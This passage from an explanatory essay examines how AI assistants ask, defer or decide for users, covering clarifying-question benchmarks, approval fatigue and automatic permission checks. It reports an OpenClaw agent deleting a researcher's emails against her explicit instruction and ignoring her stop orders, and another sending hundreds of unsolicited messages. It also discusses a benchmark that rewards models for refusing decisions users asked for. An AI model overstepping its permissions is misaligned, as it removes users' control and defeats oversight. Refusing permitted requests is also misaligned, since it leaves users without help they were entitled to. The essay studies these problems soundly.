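4. Every model answers the 500 messages, one at a time and without any further conversation.
5. Another OpenAI model, o3, marks the answers. Each starts with ten points and loses some for every fault on a list, down to a minimum of zero.

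A model's score is its average mark, as a percentage. In the tests of clarifying questions, the user's request leaves out crucial information. A model that asks about the wrong thing loses four points, so it gets 6 out of 10 if it makes no other mistake. A score of 24% therefore doesn't mean that the model asked a clarifying question in 24% of the tests.

That was roughly the average for clarifying questions (24.2%). Twelve of the older models almost never asked, scoring below 10%. The four newest models (GPT-5, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62% and 81%.

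One older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was an exception. It scored 66.9% on asking what the user meant, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit or even a request to act as a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues don't know why, and other models didn't react this way on other behaviours.

The tests of deferring are stranger. The user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. In early trials, the models consistently handed such decisions back, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user being under stress. With that added pressure, the average score was 39.2%, and developers differed widely:

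| Developer | Average score for deferring important decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

Scores could differ just as much between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 only 3.5%, so the developer is a poor guide to how a particular model will score.

Although o3 marked the answers and also got the best score among OpenAI's models, the rankings hardly changed when Sturgeon and colleagues had three other models mark the answers of the first 20 models they tested. o3's marks for deferring agreed almost perfectly with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.93, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). But o3 agreed only moderately (0.58) with the average rating of 468 crowdworkers, who rated 900 answers across the benchmark. The crowdworkers agreed even less with one another (0.32), which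 suggests that people have no settled view on what the benchmark measures.

The typical answer to these requests expressed hesitation about deciding, then recommended an option anyway. The average score was under 40%, so answers like this evidently lost a lot of points. It is debatable whether they should have, because a recommendation leaves the final say with the user, and many people want less say than that when a doctor advises them. But if someone has said they will do whatever the model recommends, two sentences of reluctance before the recommendation probably won't change what they do.

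The users in these tests have asked the model to decide, so a model that refuses is over-asking, and the benchmark gives it a higher score for refusing. Sturgeon and colleagues justify this by assuming that people shouldn't rely on current models for consequential decisions in a single exchange. The score therefore measures how far models follow a policy of refusing such decisions, rather than how well they recognise what someone wants. Whether an assistant should sometimes refuse for the person's own good is a separate question.

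A third set of tests comes closer to measuring whether models respect decisions people have already made. The user has an odd value, often something like a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between acting on it and getting a conventional benefit such as money. A model scores well if it goes along with the odd value and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models did worst, averaging 25.1%, while Meta's averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. So the models least likely to make a decision for the user were also the most likely to argue with how the user wanted to make it.

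Some people might call some of that steering frank advice. For example, someone about to give up a large salary because the other company's name is a palindrome might want to be warned against it. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values partly to avoid triggering the models' safety filters, and models may be more accommodating about ordinary tastes.

### Is more asking better?

Every request in the benchmark's tests of clarifying questions leaves out something crucial, so asking is never a mistake. An assistant that asks a sensible question whatever the request would therefore score the same as one that asks only when it needs to, though the first would be maddening to use. Sun and colleagues paired vague requests with precise ones, so their tests could distinguish the two assistants.

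Those tests are also a reason to be careful about the newest models' high scores, because a model can learn to ask more often without learning to ask well. GPT-5 was among the four models that asked most readily in HumanAgencyBench, but it was bad at following users' preferences about questions in Sun and colleagues' tests.

Sturgeon and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer a useful first attempt to a question. They advise against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise, and they suggest that future work test whether models in longer tasks weigh the value of a question against the delay it causes. The tests are in English, were written by a model, and consist of a single message each. Real users can reply "no, I meant the other Portland", so a wrong guess matters less in conversation than in the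 benchmark.

The results also date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the newest models in the study several times. A new generation can behave quite differently from the last. For example, on another of the six behaviours, declining to become a user's close friend or financial adviser, Claude 3.5 models scored 89 to 94%, while Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24%. The rise in clarifying questions could also have continued or reversed since the study.

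### When a coding agent stops to ask

In a February 2026 analysis of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Claude might also ask more often on complex tasks because they contain more decisions. If it had a 5% chance of asking at every decision, however uncertain it was, it would ask at least once in about 10% of tasks with two decisions and 23% of tasks with five, which is more than double. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often Claude asked per decision, and whether it asked about the ones it would otherwise have gotten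 wrong.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why it had stopped. These were the five most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a third of the stops were for things Claude needed to continue, such as test results or a password. Another 59% concerned what the user wanted or would allow. In Li and colleagues' simulated customer service tasks, by contrast, most of the missing information was about the world. The two results needn't conflict, because an agent can look up many facts itself and so disproportionately asks the user questions that only the user can answer.

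The largest group, choices between approaches, fits the finding that users make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code. But users don't always want to be offered a choice. The hotel owner who wants a booking page may have firm views on cancellations and none on databases. If Claude offers her two databases, she has to pick one at random, research the subject or tell Claude to choose. Asking her whether guests should pay in advance would be a better use of her time, but both questions would count in the table as the same kind of stop.

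Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features affect the results, such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts work. The comparison with interruptions is also a poor measure of overstepping, because users can interrupt only when they notice something. If Claude quietly makes a decision that the user would have wanted to make, neither count includes that decision.

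These figures also don't measure whether Claude pauses before irreversible actions, which is where its developer most wants it to pause. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent could ask at all the right moments in the other 99.2% and still fail to ask before the irreversible ones.

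### Questions that the model didn't choose to ask

Some of the requests people see come from the product's rules, whatever the model's own judgement. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the product needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. Switching on automatic approval removes these prompts, but Claude can still stop to ask what the user meant. Two people using the same model could therefore have very different impressions of how much it asks.

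Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, offers an Auto-review mode in which a second model can block the agent's actions. This model gives the agent a reason for the block, and the agent often finds a narrower or safer way to continue. Only some of the blocks reach the user. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once, whereas some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

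These two numbers measure different things. A chat can contain dozens of actions, so if 7% of chats have an interruption, a far smaller share of actions lead to one. Blocks also differ from interruptions, because the classifier may block many actions without the user hearing about it. People in this mode clearly see few questions, but it is less clear how many they would have wanted to see.

A classifier that looks for risky steps is also bad at identifying whose decision something is. It might stop an agent from deleting the wedding guest list, but it wouldn't flag a cookbook, because a cookbook is safe.

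## What goes wrong when an assistant decides too much?

In February 2026 an AI agent cleared hundreds of emails from the inbox of a safety researcher who had told it to wait for her approval. She noticed within minutes, but people may never learn of many decisions an assistant makes for them. They may also lose something by not making a decision themselves, even when the assistant chooses well.

### The emptied inbox

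Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computer and instruct through a messaging app. She gave a first-hand account in posts on X, and Willison (2026) quotes them and describes her screenshots. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that one of the posts drew close to 10 million views.

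Yue had let OpenClaw manage a small test inbox for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She wanted it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." She had let it read this inbox and make suggestions, but had reserved every decision about what to remove.

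The agent went much further. One of its commands came with the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. Another note described looping until everything old was gone. Nothing in the messages Willison quotes mentions 15 February or asks for an empty inbox. The agent seems to have inferred both the goal and the rule for reaching it.

Yue says this happened because the agent lost her instruction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and her real inbox was large enough to reach that limit. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the software then replaces older messages in the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent ones. If the summary mentioned the clean-up but left out the condition, the agent would have continued as though it had permission.

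When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction and language models tend to agree with what users suggest.

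Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success had made her overconfident. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so this problem couldn't have appeared there however long she used it.

#### Why she couldn't stop it

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

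OpenClaw had an emergency stop, but it responded only to certain phrases sent on their own, and someone watching their email disappear can't be expected to remember the exact wording. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) don't mention Yue, but the new phrases match two of her three orders, so her case probably prompted the change. According to the notes, the phrase must still be sent on its own, so her other order, "Stop don't do anything", might still fail.

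OpenClaw treated a message that didn't match a stop phrase as an ordinary message. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in a project called openskynet, the default was to hold new messages until the current run ended and then deliver them together. If Yue was using that default, the agent wouldn't have received her orders to stop until it had finished the job. OpenClaw's *Queue steering* describes a later default, under which new messages reach the agent before its next decision.

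Yan cites the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. OpenClaw could delete Yue's emails from the start, and only a sentence in a chat prevented it. If she had been able to give it read-only access, losing that instruction would have led only to some bad suggestions. Afterwards, the agent wrote her rule into a memory file, which survives compaction. The rule is now harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it.

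It isn't clear how much email Yue permanently lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while the agent told her it had trashed and archived hundreds. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have recovered most of them. Sending messages is harder to undo once people have read them. The Daily Star also mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to the contacts of Chris Boyd, a software engineer who had given it access to his iMessage account.

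### Choosing for the wrong reasons

People can hand over a choice without handing over the criteria for it. Suppose someone asks an assistant to hire the cheapest plumber who can come on Saturday. If it hires the first one to reply, it has decided that a quick reply matters more than the price. The person still gets a plumber on Saturday, so they have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

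In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents made this kind of mistake in a simulated market. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, had some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned some of them, received offers and paid for one. Its instructions were to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

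Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

$V$ is what the customer would gain from having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. $P$ is the price paid. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the flautas cost 11 dollars on average, $V$ is 22. Paying 12 dollars at a restaurant with everything the customer asked for gives a utility of 10, while paying 9 dollars at one without the required live music gives −9.

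The agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third when hiring contractors (60% versus 13.3%). The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices.

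Taking the first offer harms customers only if a later one would have been better, and another of the experiments suggests that customers did lose out. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total utility of their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept their offers because those came first. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the extra text itself may also have worsened the models' choices.

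When the researchers gave them the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so the agents weren't simply incompetent. Their competence makes the bias harder to detect, because users have little reason to check how an agent chose if it usually buys something suitable.

Shopping agents can also favour a product for its place on the page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models eight products at a time, in two rows of four, and told them to pick one for a typical person. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, such as staplers and toothpaste, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored". From the models' choices, they estimated how much each feature added to a product's appeal, $U_j$. The chance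 of choosing product $j$ is then

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's appeal, and being in the first column rather than the last added 1.122. If all eight products were identical, the model would pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, while an unbiased model would pick each 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 also picked products in the top row more often, but it picked those in the middle columns more often than those at the sides.

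A product's position influenced whether the models chose it, though no shopper would ask for a stapler because it was at the top left. Telling the models to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the effect, which persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the discount was small.

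Both studies tested models from 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but they could also have new biases. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so a user still correcting for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

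The same biases can affect a shortlist, even though the user makes the final choice. If an assistant took its three flights from the top of the page, even a careful traveller is choosing among options that were shortlisted partly by luck.

### When the choice is a good one

Unwanted help can put people off an option they might otherwise have liked. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found that when unsolicited advice contradicted people's first impressions, they tended to go against it rather than just ignore it. Psychologists call this reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened.

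If a wedding guest is leaning towards buying a vase, an assistant that says unprompted that a cookbook would be better may make the guest more determined to buy the vase. This reaction depends on the advice contradicting what the person already thinks, so an unrequested suggestion to someone with no opinion may do no harm. It also differs from the loss of confidence that follows an algorithm's mistake, because it can happen even when the advice is right.

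When an assistant acts unasked, its decision is harder to refuse than a recommendation. A guest can simply reject a recommended cookbook, but if the assistant has already ordered it, the guest has to cancel the order or put up with it. Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied recommendations, so their results don't show how much more people resent a completed purchase. The experiments on control suggest that some people would resent it a good deal, since participants gave up money to have an outcome depend on themselves.

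People can also feel that the result isn't theirs. Fiona Draxler and colleagues (2024) found an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people who had AI write text for them didn't consider themselves its owners or authors, but also didn't publicly credit the AI. Matching the text to the person's style didn't change this, but giving people more influence over the text increased their sense of ownership. So an assistant that imitates the guest's jokes may write a convincing wedding card that still doesn't feel like the guest's own. Asking the guest for one memory of the couple and building the card around it would probably help more.

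Wheeler and colleagues cite a later study in which young professionals similarly reported feeling less productive and accomplished at work when ChatGPT took away the challenge and the authorship. They had chosen to use it, so even help that people want can lead to this loss. The loss may be worse when the help is unwanted, though neither study tested that.

How much people want to feel that they wrote a text themselves depends on the text. Few people care about this for a lost-luggage claim. But when someone writes a card partly to show that they made an effort, an assistant that writes it unasked removes some of the reason for sending it, even if the recipients never find out.

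### Why silence is poor evidence of consent

Suppose the guest asks the assistant to return the couple's online reply form. The form also invites guests to a dinner on the Friday evening, and the assistant ticks "no" because the guest's flight lands too late. It then tells the guest only that it has sent the reply. The guest would gladly have caught an earlier flight, but never hears about the dinner and so doesn't complain.

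Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that people may notice little even when they see the results. In this experiment, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them without consulting them about individual deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to actual exchanges. In two versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

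The weaker model got worse deals. When the same item sold through Haiku in one of these versions and Opus in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. But participants rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

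These people had agreed to delegate, so the agents weren't overstepping. They were also in an unusually good position to spot a bad deal, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four versions before asking for their opinions, whereas someone with one assistant sees only one result. The mistake that did stand out was one agent buying a participant the exact snowboard he already owned.

An assistant that treats silence as approval can learn the wrong lesson from this. Let $q$ again be the chance that a person wanted to make a choice, $n$ the chance that they notice the assistant made it, and $k$ the chance that they complain if they notice and mind. Assume that people who didn't want the choice never complain about losing it. After the person says nothing, the chance that they wanted to choose is

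$$P(\text{wanted to choose} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{q(1-nk)}{q(1-nk) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 50% and $k$ is 80%. If the person is certain to notice the decision, their silence lowers the chance that they wanted to choose from 50% to 17%. If they notice only one such decision in five, silence lowers the chance only to 46%. If they never notice, the chance stays at 50%, so the assistant learns nothing from their silence.

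Repetition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the guest had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing each decision, ten silences in a row would bring the figure down to about 15%. But a guest who doesn't read the assistant's reports will probably miss all ten decisions. An assistant that counts these silences as ten separate approvals will become more confident about making such decisions, and the guest will have even fewer chances to notice them.

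People who do notice may also stay quiet, because it is too late to change anything or because they think correcting the assistant would take longer than living with its choice. Their silence lowers $k$ in the formula and weakens the evidence in the same way.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, wants companies to make it possible to audit everything an agent did, so that people can find out what went wrong and who is responsible. Ahmed reports that she warns against "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm. An audit would help someone like Yue, who knew that something had happened, but the guest has no reason to ask for one. The assistant could learn something from the guest's silence only if its report mentioned the dinner: "I declined Friday's dinner because you land at nine. There's an earlier flight if you'd like to go."

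## What goes wrong when an assistant asks too much?

An assistant could avoid many of these mistakes by asking before every step, but so many requests can cause approval fatigue. Suppose it first asks the guest to approve opening the invitation, checking the calendar, searching for fares and 30 other harmless steps. When it then asks whether to decline Friday's dinner, the guest may click "yes" without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm actions.

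People who skim an assistant's requests aren't necessarily lazy. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a person must read for almost three hours to get through all 1,000. That may be worth it if approving the harmful one would destroy a week's work, but few people could stay alert through 999 harmless ones.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published a controlled test of this in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.)

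Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks risky ones, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Even using the testers in addition to the check would have helped little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

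About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain the drop, but not why about 83% approved the command even early on. Those testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. They also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer who could lose a month of code. People who click without reading also get through more prompts, so the later commands may have reached less careful testers, unless the researchers chose at random when to show the command.

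Anthropic built the automatic check and ran the test to support making it the default in Claude Code. The check's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, found that when the limits of the user's request were deliberately ambiguous, the check missed more than Anthropic had reported.

People catch many more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The game warned players about threats, which made up about a third of the commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, players caught two thirds of the threats. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, but the gap between two thirds and 13.6% suggests that many of the testers could have recognised the danger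 if they had looked for it.

About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Anthropic's test didn't score testers on blocking safe commands, so someone who refused every command would have had a perfect result.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

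These are shares of flagged sessions, so the difference could come from which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 24 out of 100,000 sessions of each kind contain serious harm. If the systems flag 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the others, perhaps because the check's own blocks make a flag more likely, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though both arrangements are equally safe.

Anthropic also doesn't describe assigning people at random to manual approval or the automatic check. Developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could also go the other way if they use the automatic check for long jobs, where more can go wrong. The comparison is therefore better evidence that manual approval fails to prevent some serious harm than that the automatic check prevents more of it.

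### Responsibility without control

In the experiments on delegation, people gave up choices partly to escape responsibility for them. Too many approval prompts can put that responsibility back on them. A guest who clicks "yes" to a hotel for the wrong weekend hasn't really chosen it, but the record shows that they approved it, and they may blame themselves.

In the draft standard *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank's claim about how far people supervise its agent should fail if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". The logs might show, for instance, that an employee approved every payment within a second.

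Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference wasn't significant.

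Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more approval prompts.

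People may not realise how little they check permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before anything visibly fails, and until then careless and careful reviewers have similar records.

Some people respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them (28%) the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. This doesn't show that turning off prompts causes more incidents, because many Claude Code users turn them off too. But prompts can't protect people who have turned them off because they were tired of them. In about 31 of the reports, some of which may be among the 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the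 user's files.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to asking the user was an automatic reviewer that the user might have little or no control over.

### Questions in conversation

Questions about what someone wants seem to be less tiresome than approval prompts, at least at first. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people looked for a product by answering a system's questions. They answered 11 to 21 on average, and most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12 and 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description, so each further question also risked misleading the system. These people had signed up to answer questions, and someone using an assistant to save time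 would probably stop sooner.

Even a few good questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one sound answer and two that each broke a stated requirement.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
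|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People rated the questions as useful and not much effort. But they were more willing to accept the answers that followed, whether sound or faulty, and the gap in acceptance between the two hardly changed (22 points without questions, 24 with them). They accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in something else. For example, someone who had said they would install the lock themselves might receive a suitable lock that arrived a week after their deadline.

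Answers that followed questions also matched people's preferences better, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer. Either way, someone who has just told the assistant what hotels they like may be less likely to notice that it booked the wrong weekend.

Few people enjoy answering the same question twice. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn how four simulated users wanted to be treated, including when to confirm and when to act alone. Across 99 sessions with each user, agents that retrieved past exchanges did no better than agents with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files did better, but they also applied preferences where they didn't belong. For example, such an agent might learn that a user is happy for it to send work emails unchecked, and then message the user's mother without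 asking.

### Refusing to recommend

An assistant can also ask too much by handing back a decision it was asked to make, even if it doesn't ask a question. Suppose the guest describes two hotels and writes, "Just tell me which one." The assistant lists six considerations for each and concludes that the choice depends on the guest's priorities. The guest still has to choose and now has 12 considerations to weigh, which could make choice overload more likely.

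People tend to think less of human advisers who leave the choice to them when a decision is difficult and uncertain. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* covers six experiments with 3,867 people, according to the abstract quoted by Bownds (2020). In them, people judged such advisers as less competent and less helpful than advisers who told them what to do. They were also less likely to return to these advisers or recommend them, and paid them less. The advisers didn't expect any of this. ConsultantLive reports that the effect on judgements held whether or not people had asked what they should do.

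This can be consistent with the finding that people resist unwanted recommendations, because a guest who can't tell two hotels apart has no favourite for the advice to contradict.

The experiments measured what people thought of their advisers, not whether the advice was good. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge. Its 599 participants rated an AI's answers to factual questions. They liked correct answers best, but they preferred false answers to "I'm unable to answer that question", even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusal made people more satisfied only when refusals were rare.

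A developer who trained a model purely on satisfaction would therefore risk teaching it to bluff. But an assistant can recommend a hotel without bluffing by saying which one it would pick and what it doesn't know. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to rely on them. Lower reliance is useful when the assistant has a real doubt, but not when it hedges out of habit.

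Holding back may suit some people better than others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For some, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option:

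| | AI always advised | AI sometimes held back |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The drop in the second row could easily be due to chance. The rise among self-rated experts coincided with a lighter mental burden, which suggests that they tire of weighing advice much as developers tire of reading prompts. However, only 115 people counted as experts. Participants had also read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, so they might have reacted differently to an assistant that only said "it depends."

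When asked to choose between the two hotels, the assistant could say, "I'd take the one by the church, unless you mind the bells." This gives the guest the recommendation they asked for and the one fact that would change it, and they can still choose the other hotel.

### Fewer, larger questions

People may pay more attention if an assistant asks less often, and about the plan instead of each action. It could write to the guest, "I'll book the Friday flight that lands at nine and a hotel near the church, and decline that evening's dinner. Is that right?" This question might replace 30 prompts, and it gives the guest a chance to keep the dinner.

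Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which is consistent with this idea. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers also said they stepped in mostly because of problems that a plan could reveal. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named risky or destructive commands.

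Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled how long people take to check an agent's work, find a mistake and have the agent redo everything after it. They then chose the checkpoints that would minimise the total time. In one task, they assumed that the agent would get each of 12 steps right 91% of the time. At that rate, it would complete the whole task without a mistake only 32% of the time, so a single check at the end would often come too late.

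In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised simulated agents. With a few checkpoints during the task, tasks took 13.5% less time than with one check at the end, each check was 38% shorter, and 81% of participants preferred having the checkpoints. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, where checkpoints saved about 29% of the time, while they added 4.5% when mistakes came late. The researchers suspect that early mistakes often come from poorly communicated goals, and suggest that agents show people a plan before starting.

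They didn't test that suggestion, and they didn't compare their checkpoints with asking at every step. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, which makes it easier to stay alert than when mistakes are rare. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would still read the checkpoints after a month.

People could start approving plans out of habit too, and each careless "yes" would then cover more actions. A plan also leaves out things nobody knows yet. If the only room left near the church turns out to be non-refundable, the assistant should ask again before paying for it.

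An experiment could test whether people stay more attentive when an assistant asks only about plans and irreversible steps than when it asks about every action. Researchers could give two groups the same errands for several weeks, assign each group one of these approaches, and occasionally show both the same mistake to see which group catches it more often.

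## Should an assistant take every decision a person wants to hand over?

Suppose the wedding guest writes, "I can't face this. You decide whether I go, and send the reply." The guest's wishes are clear, so handing the decision back would be over-asking. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them or for someone else, so it may not be right for an assistant to make every decision it is asked to make.

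### Three answers

One answer is that the assistant should accept, because the guest has already decided not to choose. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) describes the strategies people use to avoid decisions or make them easier. Someone might adopt a rule, such as never borrowing money, follow a presumption they drop only for a good reason, or leave the matter to a wise friend. Picking one of these strategies is itself a decision, and people who never did so would spend much of their lives deliberating.

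Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit compare the strategies by how much work they take and how many mistakes they cause. A rule takes thought in advance and little afterwards, while flipping a coin takes almost none at either time. Delegating is easy for the person but passes the burden to whoever decides instead. That burden limits how often people can reasonably ask a friend to decide for them, but it hardly limits how often they can ask an assistant, so AI makes delegating more attractive than it used to be.

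Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that institutions can be paternalistic when they override people's wish not to choose. He is more favourable to asking people to choose if they can decline and receive a default instead. On this view, the assistant could check that the guest really wants it to decide, but going on to insist that only the guest could settle the matter would overrule the guest about how to run their own life. Sunstein thinks whether delegating is wise depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm mistakes would do.

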